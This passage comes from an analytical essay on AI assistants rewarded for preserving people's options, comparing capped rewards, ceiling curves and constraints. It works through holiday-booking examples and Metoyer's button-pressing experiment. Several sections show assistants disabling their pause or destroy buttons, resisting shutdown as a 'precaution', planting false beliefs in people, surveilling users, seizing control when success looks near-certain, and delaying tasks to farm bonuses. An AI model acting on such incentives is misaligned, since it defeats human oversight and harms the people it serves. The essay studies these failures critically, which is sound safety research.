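Each extra item adds a goal but lowers the chance of attaining all the others. Individual power is highest at k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is e^β − 1 when ζ = 2. With β = 2, this gives about 6 items:

| Items on the menu | Chance of choosing the right one | Individual power, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 |

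Channel-capacity empowerment does not account for mistakes, so an assistant that maximized it would offer as many items as possible. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their assistant will avoid overwhelming people.

That conclusion is only partly right. With ζ = 2, the best menu for a fairly reliable person is always one from which they choose wrongly about half the time. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham consider values of β from about 3 to 7, which correspond to menus of 19 to about 1,100 items. A larger ζ helps, since with ζ = 3 the best menu is half as long and the person chooses correctly about two times in three. If the assistant adds a good search function that makes the person more reliable, β rises and the best menu gets longer.

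The same model of mistakes gives the assistant a reason to check commands. If a patient person makes an error 10% of the time, the assistant in the 2026 paper asks for confirmation once and then obeys, because a person whose commands are never carried out can't attain the goals behind them. But this example assumes that the assistant values only the person's present power. An assistant that also values their later power has a reason to ask more often, because the decision stays open while it waits. A stronger form of this incentive kept Du and colleagues' copilot hovering.

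### Pause buttons and dangerous options

Both papers consider an assistant that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. A working pause button gives the person another option, but they lose the assistant's help while it is paused. Destroying the assistant ends that help permanently.

In the 2026 example, a person has a power of 100 while the assistant is active and 90 while it is not, and the assistant's γ is 0.99. The assistant disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to use it. The assistant keeps the pause button working if the person uses it less than about one time in eleven.

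The figure of one in eleven holds if 100 and 90 are numbers of options and the button adds one more, which gives the person 101 options while the assistant is active and 91 while it is paused. But the 2026 paper labels these quantities as bits, and an extra bit would double the person's options. The next table applies the paper's formula, with ξ = η = 1, to both ways of counting and shows how often a person may pause the assistant before it prefers to disable the button.

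| Options with the assistant active, and without it | The button adds one option | The button doubles the options |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 90 | Up to 9% of the time | Any amount |
| 1,000 and 100 | Up to 0.01% of the time | Up to 11% of the time |

Whichever way we count, an assistant that adds more to a person's options is quicker to disable its pause button. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this, but say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since the assistant disables the button only when doing so increases human power as they measure it. However, the assistant relies on its own estimate of how much it helps. If that estimate is far too high, the assistant has a strong reason to stop people from pausing it when they have a strong reason to do so.

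The curve can also make the assistant overprotective. In the 2025 paper's example, the assistant can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person has 100 options, having the pill adds at most one more, which is worth about 0.0001. A coma would leave them with one option and reduce the value by about 1 at every later moment. With γ = 0.99, the assistant provides the pill only if their chance of taking it is below about one in a million per step. Most people would welcome this caution with a coma pill, but the arithmetic is similar for a motorcycle or a pair of skis. The person already has many options, so one more adds little, and a small risk of losing nearly all of them outweighs it.

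### The gridworld experiment

The two papers include only one experiment, and it is small. Heitzig and Potham built a gridworld, a simulated floor plan made of square cells, in which a locked door stood between a simulated person and the cell they wanted to reach. Only a robot could open the door, using a key that lay elsewhere, but it did not know which cell that was. The researchers treated every open cell as a possible goal.

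In the first phase of training, the program learned how the person would behave for each possible goal. In the second, it used this model to calculate the person's power in different situations, and the robot learned by trial and error to increase that power. The settings were ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and γ = 0.99, and the parameter that sets how strongly the robot favours better plans was 5.

In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way so the person could pass. This shows that the measure can produce a useful sequence of actions without a task reward. The runs provide no evidence about levelling off, because every helpful step opened up more cells and nothing competed with opening them. They also could not test how the design shares power between people, because there was only one person in the grid.

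### What the researchers warn about

Heitzig and Potham describe several ways the assistant might behave badly. It may gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. It may also deceive people. In one example, two people with one goal each must decide whether to cooperate. If they know what to expect of each other, one exploits the other, and they succeed with probabilities 1 and 1/3. If each wrongly believes that the other will refuse to cooperate, both cooperate, and each succeeds with probability 3/4. With ζ = 2 and ξ = η = 1, the honest outcome scores −10 and the deceptive one about −3.6, so the assistant has a reason to create the false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and what they actually do.

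Another weakness, which the 2026 paper notes, is that a goal counts for more if the list of possible goals splits it into many variants. The paper suggests treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But the lamp's 1,024 shades, which nobody cares about, would then count as 1,024 goals, and the measure would lose much of its advantage over channel capacity.

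The researchers also worry that the assistant's model of the world, and especially of human behaviour, could be wrong in ways that make its plans look good. This is one reason they chose soft maximization over always picking the highest-scoring plan. They call for tests with real people and for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders look for ways to make the system fail.

### Using the measure as a constraint

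Heitzig and Potham mention another use for their measure that comes closer to the idea of keeping enough options. An assistant could pursue another objective on the condition that L never falls, or never falls below its starting level. They warn that such a condition may be impossible to meet. An appendix to the 2026 paper gives a version for an assistant that infers what its user wants and helps with it. This assistant may take an action if the expected long-term result is at least as good as keeping everyone's combined power at today's level forever.

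The researchers do not analyse how this assistant would behave, but its incentives would differ from those of an assistant that maximizes L. Once an action meets the condition, the assistant gains nothing from adding further options, as with a hard cap. The threshold is people's current power, even if that is far less than they need or more than they will ever use.

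## What the assistant does when options compete with a task reward

Most assistants have a task, so a designer who wants to protect a person's options must decide how much task reward those options are worth. The simplest objective is a weighted sum like the lander copilot's, task reward + λ × option value. The option value can be uncapped bits, bits with a hard cap, or a ceiling curve.

### Four holiday plans

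Suppose a person could go on holiday to any of 16 places and asks an assistant to save them money. The task reward is the amount saved, in hundreds of pounds. Under plan A, the assistant books nothing, which saves nothing and leaves all 16 places open. Under plan D, it buys a non-refundable trip to one place and saves £900. Plans B and C fall in between. The assistant knows what each plan leads to and picks the one with the highest total of task reward and option value.

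| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | |
| Options left | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 | |
| Total with uncapped bits, λ = 3 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 | A |
| Total with a hard cap at 2 bits, λ = 3 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 9 | C |
| Total with a hard cap at 2 bits, λ = 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | D |
| Total with −λ/N, λ = 8 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | C |
| Total with −λ/N, λ = 30 | −1.88 | −1.75 | −2.5 | −21 | B |

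When bits are uncapped and λ = 3, the assistant values each doubling of the person's options at £300, so it books nothing. With a cap at 2 bits, it gets no credit for leaving more than four places open, so it chooses the plan that saves the most while leaving four. If λ is 1, it buys the non-refundable trip.

The next table shows what the assistant chooses at every weight.

| Option value | D | C | B | A |
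|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped bits | λ below 2 | 2 to 2.5 | Never | Above 2.5 |
| Hard cap at 2 bits | λ below 2 | Above 2 | Never | Never |
| Ceiling curve, −1/N | λ below 5.3 | 5.3 to 24 | 24 to 32 | Above 32 |

A designer who wants plan C has to set the weight λ between 2 and 2.5 if bits are uncapped. With the hard cap, any weight above 2 works. The ceiling curve allows a fairly wide range, but if λ is large enough, even the curve's small gains are worth more than the task, and the assistant goes back to booking nothing.

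### A cap is not a floor

A hard cap limits what the assistant can gain from options, but it doesn't guarantee that the person keeps enough of them. Plan D leaves the person 2 bits short of the threshold and saves £400 more than plan C. At λ = 1 the assistant counts this as a loss of 2 and a gain of 4, so it chooses plan D. In general, it will leave a person d bits below the threshold if this raises the task reward by more than λ × d. It prefers plan C here only if λ is greater than 4/2 = 2. If plan D saved £10,000, λ would have to be greater than 47.5.

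A designer who knows the largest possible difference in task reward between two plans, R, can calculate a weight, λ, that always protects the threshold. The calculation uses the smallest possible shortfall, which is one option. If the threshold is four options, dropping to three loses log2(4/3) = 0.415 bits, so a λ of about 2.4R is enough. If the threshold is 32 options, dropping to 31 loses only 0.046 bits, so λ has to be about 22R. If the task reward has no upper limit, no weight is large enough.

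The cap also reduces the assistant's penalty for taking away all but one of a person's options. With λ = 3, cutting a person from 1,024 options to one loses the assistant 30 points if bits are uncapped, but 6 points if they are capped at 2.

Setting λ extremely high is also unsafe, because real plans carry risks. With a cap at 2 bits and λ = 1,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the person with a single option lowers the assistant's expected score by 2 points, and the assistant would give up £200 of the person's savings to avoid that chance.

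### Surplus options have no price

An assistant with a hard cap gives no credit for options above the threshold, so it would cut the person from 16 places to 4 to save them a penny. An assistant with the ceiling curve and λ = 8 loses 1.5 points from the same cut, so it would make the cut only to save them more than £150.

The hard cap is right if the person has no use for the other 12 places. But whenever options and savings conflict, the task reward pushes the assistant towards keeping only as many places as the threshold requires, with no spares. If two of the four remaining places turn out to be fully booked, the person has only two left. A designer who uses a hard cap should therefore set the threshold somewhat above what the person needs.

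### Constraints and strict priority

A designer can also drop the weight and make the threshold a strict constraint. The assistant then picks the plan with the highest task reward among those that leave at least 2 bits. In the holiday example it always picks plan C, even if plan D saves a million pounds.

Sometimes no plan meets the constraint, a problem Heitzig and Potham warn about in their own version. If a strike leaves only three places within reach, the assistant has no acceptable plan, and the designer has to decide separately what it should do. An assistant with a capped reward can still rank its plans.

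Strict priority fills the gap by having the assistant first maximize min(bits, 2) and use the task reward only to break ties. In the example it picks plan C, and if it can leave at most three places, it leaves three. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose this kind of ranking for a different problem, getting an AI to obey an instruction to shut down. They argue that obeying must be worth infinitely more than the task, which no finite weight can express.

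Giving options strict priority over the task reward makes sense only with a cap, since otherwise the assistant would always pick plan A. Even with a cap, it works badly under uncertainty. If a plan raises the chance of leaving the person with too few options by even one in a billion, the assistant rejects it, however much it would save. Two real plans almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the task reward would almost never matter.

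A constraint on the average number of bits can also make the assistant act at random. Suppose it must leave at least 1 bit on average. The best single plan that meets this requirement is C, which leaves 2 bits and has a reward of 5. If the assistant instead tosses a coin between C and D, which leaves none, it still averages 1 bit and its expected reward rises to 7, but half the time the person ends up with the non-refundable trip.

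*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) explains that this is a general difference between constraints and rewards. When a goal has a constraint, the only best policy (rule for choosing actions) may be a random one, whereas an agent that maximizes a single reward always has a best policy that involves no chance. In the holiday example, no weight makes the coin toss better than both plans. At λ = 2, plan C, plan D and the coin toss all score the same, and at any other weight one of the plans beats the coin toss.

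The assistant may need to act randomly in only some situations. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states that, for a standard class of problems, the best policy under L constraints is random in at most L situations. However, *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) shows that the best policy can also depend on how likely the agent is to start in each situation. Without constraints, one policy is best from every starting point. When a constraint applies to an average over starting points, a surplus in one can make up for a shortfall in another, so an assistant could leave one person with too few options because it usually leaves people with more than enough.

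### When the assistant earns the bonus at every step

The holiday assistant makes one decision, but most assistants act over many steps and can earn rewards at each. Suppose an assistant earns 1 point at every step at which the person has enough options, and 10 points for finishing its task. If γ is 0.95, each step of delay makes a reward count for 5% less. A bonus that continues forever is then worth

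1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20

If the bonus stops when the task ends, an assistant that finishes after t steps receives 20 − 10 × 0.95^t points. It gets 10 points for finishing at once, 14 for finishing after ten steps and 20 for never finishing, so it never finishes. The cap doesn't prevent this, because it limits the bonus at each step but not the number of steps. The task reward would have to exceed 20 points for the assistant to finish, or 100 if γ were 0.99.

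The ceiling curve instead gives the assistant a reason to end the task early, even by failing. An assistant that earns −1/N at every step gets −0.25 per step while the person has four options, which adds up to −5, and ending the task early avoids this loss. Adding 1 to the curve makes each of these steps worth 0.75, which again gives the assistant a reason to delay.

Researchers have seen both effects in agents that learn from demonstrations. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents that received only positive rewards stayed active without completing their tasks. With only negative rewards, agents in the simpler environments learned to complete the task even when the reward contained no information from the demonstrations, because finishing ended the penalties.

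The size of the bonus also affects what is learned. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compares bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step for keeping a simulated walker upright. When the researchers tested the walker without the bonus, it did best if it had been trained with 1 point. With 0 it had trouble learning to walk at all, and with 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of its reward.

One solution is to keep rewarding the assistant for the options a person still has after the task ends. Training programs often stop all rewards when an agent succeeds, even though the person still has those options. If the designer adds the remaining 20 points as a lump sum, finishing with enough options left earns 30 points, while waiting forever earns 20. The weight λ must also be smaller than in a single decision. At γ = 0.95, a bit that lasts forever counts 20 times, so the condition in the holiday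 example changes from λ > 2 to λ > 0.1 per step.

Giving the bonus only once, for reaching the threshold, would also stop it from building up. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that one-time bonuses can still change which course of action an agent prefers. Some change is intended here, because the bonus is meant to make the assistant protect options. But after receiving the bonus, the assistant would lose no reward by taking the options away again.

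### Paying for changes in options

A designer can correct this by charging the assistant for every loss as well as paying it for every gain. In potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, each state s has a potential Φ(s). For a step from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ can be the value of the person's options. As *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains, this extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The reason is that the payments cancel. Each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, so the total over T steps is

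γ^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

In the usual version, the last potential is zero, so the total is −Φ(first state) whatever the assistant does. If having enough options has a potential of 1, the assistant in the previous example gets 10 − 1 = 9 points for finishing at once and −1 for never finishing, so it no longer has a reason to delay.

But with this kind of shaping, the assistant also no longer has a reason to protect options. The holiday assistant would pick plan D at any weight. The extra reward may help it learn faster, but once it has learned the best policy, it acts as if nobody had rewarded it for options. Researchers have extended the method to other bonuses, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the effect as letting the agent collect its bonuses and then subtracting them all at the last step. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024)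 recommends the method as a safety measure for agents that might chase a bonus instead of doing their task. The method suits bonuses that exist only to help an agent learn.

The designer can keep some protection by not setting the last potential to zero. The assistant then gets credit once for the options it leaves at the end, as in the table of holiday plans. The options a person has before then don't affect the total, so an assistant could hold somebody's passport for a year and return it on the last day without losing any reward.

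### How close the experiments come

No published experiment appears to have trained an assistant on both capped human empowerment and a task reward. Du and colleagues used no cap, and Heitzig and Potham used no task reward. Ellis and colleagues set a threshold, but it limits only the length of suggestions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* leaves further tests to a companion paper.

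The closest evidence on capped rewards comes from an experiment that involved no person. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether an agent will neglect its task for a bonus with a strict upper limit. The bonus works like hunger, with three needs that grow slowly: to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need is a number from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, and picking up an object or opening a door can reduce the matching need to zero.

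The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of its needs, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent gains reward equal to any fall in its drive and loses reward equal to any rise. This also rewards changes, but without the final subtraction. Since the drive can't fall below zero, the agent can gain at most 0.75 from its needs in one attempt.

Metoyer used two small simulated worlds. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns up to 1 point, less if the agent is slow. Some agents also had a reset button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it did not advance the task, but at the start of an attempt it gave the agent the full 0.75.

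Metoyer trained 20 agents in each setting for 2 million steps each, using PPO, a widely used trial-and-error algorithm. The settings differed in how fast the needs grew and in whether PPO used normalization, a common technique that rescales the learning signal in each batch of experience. Metoyer counted an agent as solving the task if it succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training.

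| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

When Metoyer trained agents on the DoorKey task reward alone, with normalization on, 11 of 20 solved it. Adding needs therefore helped agents that had to act in the world to satisfy them, and hurt agents that could press a button instead. With normalization off, no agent trained on the task reward alone solved DoorKey, so that setting can't show whether having needs and a button was worse than having no needs.

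### Why the agents failed

The reward favoured solving the task. An agent that failed could earn at most 0.75 in total. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and also solving the task. The trained agents earned about 0.7 in DoorKey. They picked up the key in 73–92% of attempts but opened the door in only 14–17%.

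These agents had not learned to press the button constantly either. Their behaviour stayed close to random. Depending on the setting, they pressed it on 6–27% of steps, while an agent that chose among its seven actions at random would press it on 14%. Metoyer suggests that near-random behaviour already collected most of the 0.75, and that the frequent small rewards from the button masked the rare one for reaching the goal. The experiments did not test this explanation.

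Charging for each press fixed the problem in DoorKey:

| Cost per press | Agents that solved DoorKey | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty for a press exceeds about 0.011. Agents learned more slowly with a penalty of 0.1 than without a button, but they all solved the task.

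The cap did help with another problem, which Metoyer calls farming. Some DoorKey agents without a button repeatedly picked up and dropped the key to satisfy the same need. With normalization on, farming became more common as the needs grew faster, rising from none of 20 agents at 1/160 to 18 of 20 at 1/30. With normalization off, no agent with the capped reward farmed, but all 20 agents that received a fixed reward for every event, with no limit, did, at about 297 pick-ups per attempt.

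Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments, although readers have only the paper's word for when. Of 23 hypotheses, these nine failed:

- A formula based on growth, discounting and the size of the bonus would predict how many agents farm. Lowering γ should have nearly stopped farming but made no difference.
- Agents that could earn each payment only once would not count as farmers. All ten did, but only because the rule mistook long, aimless attempts for farming.
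- Farming starts before an agent first finds the goal. Starting agents near the goal should then have reduced it, but 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise.
- Larger bonuses would cause more farming unless normalization cancelled the effect. With normalization off, nobody farmed at any size.
- Needs that grow back would make agents learn the task and finish it sooner. They did neither.
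- Normalization would lead more agents to press the button repeatedly. Every agent passed the mark of five presses per attempt with or without it.
- Agents would keep pressing at a cost of 0.1 and fail the task. All 20 solved it.
- Farming would also occur in KeyCorridor. It appeared early in training but did not last.
- At least a fifth of the agents that found the goal and later failed would have partly learned the task first. Only 7 of 77 had.

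The button's effect is large and appeared in both tasks, but Metoyer tested only one learning algorithm, with nearly the same settings throughout. In particular, nobody knows whether the agents would still fail if the algorithm encouraged random exploration more or less strongly.

### How far this applies to a person's options

Like a capped reward for options, Metoyer's reward has a limit and competes with a task. The experiment shows that an agent can fail to learn its task even when the bonus it can gain is limited.

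The agent's needs keep growing, so the button produces a new reward every time. A person's options don't usually shrink on their own, so once an assistant has brought them up to the threshold, a capped reward stays constant and is less likely to outweigh the task reward. The button also changes the agent's needs directly, whereas an assistant has to change something in the world, or at least its estimate of what the person can do.

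An assistant might still find an easy way to raise that estimate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' lamp with 1,024 useless shades is an example. With a cap at 3 bits, the lamp ties with the panel of eight useful buttons instead of beating it, so the assistant chooses the lamp if it is slightly cheaper to install.

Metoyer could penalize the reset because it was a single, known button. To do the same for a person's options, a designer would have to identify which of the assistant's actions add options the person can't use.

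## Capping the expected number of options versus capping each outcome

Each holiday plan had one certain result. When a plan could turn out in several ways, the designer has to decide whether to cap the average or cap each possible result before averaging. With E[...] for the expected value and c for the threshold, these are:

- Outside cap: min(E[bits], c)
- Inside cap: E[min(bits, c)]

Suppose the threshold is 3 bits, or eight options. Plan X leaves 3 bits for certain. Plan Y has a 10% chance of leaving 30 bits, about a billion options, and a 90% chance of leaving 0 bits, a single outcome the person can't change.

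| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected bits | 3 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| Score with an outside cap | 3 | 3 |
| Score with an inside cap | 3 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |

An assistant with the outside cap is indifferent between the plans, so it picks Y if Y saves the person a penny, even though Y leaves them no choice nine times out of ten. This assistant is an expectation satisficer, because any plan that leaves 3 bits on average is good enough. An assistant with the inside cap is a capped-utility maximizer, and at λ = 1 it would give up to 2.7 points of task reward to get X instead of Y.

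The two caps give different scores only if a plan might leave the person with more options than the threshold and might also leave them with fewer. Capping the expected number lets a surplus in one outcome make up for a shortfall in another, which capping each outcome prevents.

Measuring options in bits makes such gambles harder to find. To average 3 bits, a plan with a 99% chance of leaving one option would need a 1% chance of leaving 2^300 options, or about 2 × 10^90. If the designer instead capped the expected number of options at eight, a 10% chance of 71 options and a 90% chance of one would reach the cap, since 0.1 × 71 + 0.9 × 1 = 8.

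The outside cap also makes the assistant toss a coin between holiday plans C and D again. With a cap at 1 bit and λ = 3, plan C scores 8 and plan D scores 9. The coin toss has an expected task reward of 7 and leaves 1 bit on average, so it scores 7 + 3 × 1 = 10, more than either plan. With an inside cap, the coin toss scores 8.5, the average of the two plans' scores, so the assistant chooses plan D, the non-refundable trip.

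### Paperclips, patients and video files

Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent with a target of nine paperclips, which is content once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. One commenter wrote this agent's objective as min(E[paperclips], 9) and pointed out that the agent would be satisfied with a 10^-100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, since that gamble averages ten. The commenter found E[min(paperclips, 9)] a more natural reading of "satisficer", because an agent with that objective would turn down the gamble and make nine paperclips. In reply to a similar suggestion, Armstrong said that agents with bounded utility are already maximizers, whereas his satisficer would tend to become one.

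Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several rewards at once, make the same distinction. They use "scalarised expected returns" when the function that combines the rewards is applied outside the expectation, to the averages, and "expected scalarised returns" when it is applied inside, to each outcome. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy earns an average of 1.5 per step for each of two objectives, and another earns 1 for each. The first policy is better if only the averages matter, but its combined score is zero in every run, so the second is better if each run has to succeed on its own.

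*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains when to average outcomes before scoring them and when to score each one first. A company that processes large numbers of videos a day cares about average speed and power use, so it can average first. A patient goes through a treatment once and cares about their own outcome, so each possible outcome has to be scored before averaging. The paper lists saturation among the preferences for which this order matters.

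A person whose options are at stake is in the patient's position. Even a company with a million users shouldn't treat them like video files, because if it gave them all plan Y, about 900,000 would have no choice at all and the other 100,000 would have a billion options each.

Mertens and colleagues also describe a third placement, which applies the cap to each time step separately. Suppose a person has 30 bits on one day and none on the next nine. A 3-bit cap on the ten-day average leaves the full 3 bits, but the same cap on each day gives an average of 0.3. The researchers argue that one problem can need several placements at once. In their example, a worker who handles toxic substances can be harmed by a high dose in a day, a month or several months. Similarly, a person might need a few options every day and many more at some point in the year.

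*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula that allows a curve both inside and outside the average, and explains why the two placements require different methods. The value of an action depends on everything the agent might have done in other circumstances if the curve is outside, and on what the agent has already collected in this run if it is inside.

### Measuring before or after the dice fall

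An inside cap stops the assistant from choosing plan Y only if the assistant measures the person's options after the chance events have been resolved. Empowerment measured before then already averages over those events. Suppose a person can press any of 2^30 buttons, each with its own result, but the machine works only one time in ten and otherwise shows an error. Let h be the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the machine works. If the person presses a button at random, the uncertainty about the result is h + 0.1 × 30 bits before we know which button they pressed and h bits afterwards. The person's empowerment is the difference, 3 bits.

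This is plan Y in another form. An assistant that measures empowerment before the person presses a button gives the machine the maximum score, even with an inside cap. If the assistant can tell beforehand whether the machine will work, and scores the two cases separately, the machine gets 0.3.

The measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* averages both before and after applying the bounded term −2^(−ξI). The first average, over chance, gives a person's capability C for each goal. The second is over possible futures. For the moment of choice alone, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, eight certain options give a term of −0.125. The unreliable machine gives each goal a capability of 0.1, so the person has log2(2^30 × 0.1²) = 23.4 bits and a term of about −0.0000001. The machine therefore scores higher, although it fails the person nine times out of ten. If whether the machine works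 is already settled when the person chooses, its terms average about −0.9 and the eight certain options score higher.

A higher ζ makes unreliable goals count for less, but ζ would have to exceed about 8 to reverse the first ranking. The uncertainty-aversion parameter ρ doesn't help at that moment, because it applies to differences between futures, and C is already an average over the machine's possible failures.

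### Options have a limit, but certainty doesn't

Suppose the assistant caps option value at 3 bits in each outcome separately. A plan that leaves the person at least 3 bits with probability p, and 0 bits otherwise, has an option value of 3p. Options beyond the cap add nothing, but raising p always adds value. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.027, the same as raising it from 0.5 to 0.509. At λ = 1, the assistant takes every precaution that adds more option value than it takes away from the rest of the objective.

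The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* illustrates this with the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*. The broom gets 1 point if a cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so extra water has no value in itself. But if the broom has resources to spare and is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will keep fetching water in case there is a leak. An agent can also use spare resources to check its work. Armstrong's post mentions an agent with bounded utility that keeps recounting the paperclips it has already made.

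Diminishing returns would not by themselves prevent this kind of behaviour, contrary to what a reader's comment in a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, suggests. A maximizer's score rises linearly with the probability of the better outcome, whatever curve it uses to value options. The ceiling curve, −1/N, therefore still rewards certainty. If the person has either eight options or one, each extra percentage point of probability for the eight adds 0.00875 to the score.

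A designer might welcome some of this. If there is a 1% chance that someone will lose all their choices, it seems right to reduce it. But preventing the assistant's own shutdown can also count as a precaution. Suppose the person keeps 3 bits with probability 0.999 while the assistant is running and 0.95 if somebody switches it off, which has a 10% chance of happening. Preventing the shutdown raises the overall probability from 0.9941 to 0.999, which is worth about 0.015. The assistant therefore has a small reason to guard itself, even if nobody rewarded it for surviving. Heitzig and Potham's assistant might disable its own destroy button, and they expect it to protect its existence and functionality more generally.

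The assistant also has a reason to watch the person. If there is a 1% chance that they will sign away all their options, and monitoring would prevent half of these cases, monitoring is worth another 0.015. Monitoring need not reduce the number of things the person can do, so their loss of privacy may not affect the measure. Unless the designer makes an exception for deliberate choices, the assistant has the same reason to prevent a marriage or a house purchase as to prevent a fraud.

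With a hard cap, the assistant can also trade the person's surplus options for greater certainty. Suppose the person has 1,024 options and a 1% chance of losing all but one. The assistant could reduce these to eight well-protected options, with only a 0.1% chance of losing all but one.

| Option value | Leave 1,024 options | Cut to eight and protect them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped bits | 9.9 | 2.997 | Leave them |
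| Outside cap at 3 bits | 3 | 2.997 | Leave them |
| Inside cap at 3 bits | 2.97 | 2.997 | Cut to eight |
| Ceiling curve, −1/N, inside the average | −0.011 | −0.126 | Leave them |

An assistant with the ceiling curve would accept this improvement in safety only if the person kept at least 101 options. The outside cap protects the 1,024 options only narrowly, and the two choices would tie if the smaller set had nine options instead of eight.

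### Why the assistant might avoid drastic steps

Drastic precautions can go wrong, which counts against them. Suppose the person already has a 99.99% chance of keeping 3 bits, for an option value of 2.9997. The assistant could seize control of everything that threatens those options, but the attempt would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and leaving the person with none. Even if success made the options perfectly safe, the expected value of trying would be 2.997, so the assistant does nothing.

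Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to an AI's own wealth. It proposes training AIs to value wealth of w dollars at roughly 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises towards a ceiling of 1. Such an AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People could therefore pay it not to rebel, as long as it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion.

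Forethought concedes that this fails for an AI that is almost certain to succeed, and the same is true of the assistant. If its attempt to seize control had a one-in-100,000 chance of failing, the expected value would be 2.99997 and the assistant would go ahead. A bounded reward therefore gives less protection as the assistant becomes more capable, unless greater capability also makes the person's options safe by ordinary means.

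Making the curve level off sooner can make another kind of bad behaviour more attractive. Forethought compares a 51% chance of being paid $394 with a 99% chance of stealing $10. An AI with the value function above would rather be paid. If we replace 0.01 in the formula with 0.1, stealing scores 0.63 and payment 0.51, so the AI steals.

### When costs put an end to it

Precautions take time and money, and their benefits soon become tiny, so the worry about certainty often doesn't apply. If the probability of failure is q, all possible precautions together are worth at most λ × 3q. With λ = 1, an assistant that loses 0.001 points of task reward for every precaution will stop once q is below about one in 3,000.

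But the assistant's objective has to include a penalty for taking precautions. Monitoring someone through a phone they already carry barely reduces task reward, and their annoyance doesn't reduce it at all unless the designer includes it. The penalty also has to continue after the task is done, because an assistant that has finished booking a holiday may have hours of computing time left and no other use for it. Penalizing every action helps, but the assistant can incur the penalty once by starting a program that then takes precautions automatically.

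A large weight on options makes the problem worse. At λ = 22R, the weight that always protects a threshold of 32 options (R is again the largest possible difference in task reward), raising the probability of keeping those 5 bits from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth

22R × 5 × 0.009 ≈ R

The assistant would give up almost the entire task for this one improvement. A smaller λ reduces this effect but no longer guarantees the threshold.

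### What discounting changes

A γ below 1 limits how much the assistant can gain by making the person's options safer. Suppose the assistant earns 3 points at every step while the person has enough options, and at each step the person has a chance h of losing all their options for good. The expected total is 3/(1 − γ(1 − h)). The table shows how much the assistant gains by reducing h.

| Reduction in the risk per step | Gain with γ = 0.9 | Gain with γ = 0.99 |
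|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 0.1% | 2.2 | 122 |
| From 0.1% to 0.01% | 0.24 | 24 |
| From 0.01% to zero | 0.03 | 2.9 |

So discounting weakens the drive for certainty but doesn't end it on its own. It makes the gains small enough for modest drawbacks to outweigh them, and it has the most effect on how the assistant treats distant dangers. At γ = 0.99 per day, a day one year from now counts for 2.6% as much as today. The assistant then has little reason to prepare for dangers that are decades away, but also little reason to protect the person's options next year. Discounting has much less effect on immediate dangers, such as somebody who is about to switch the assistant off.

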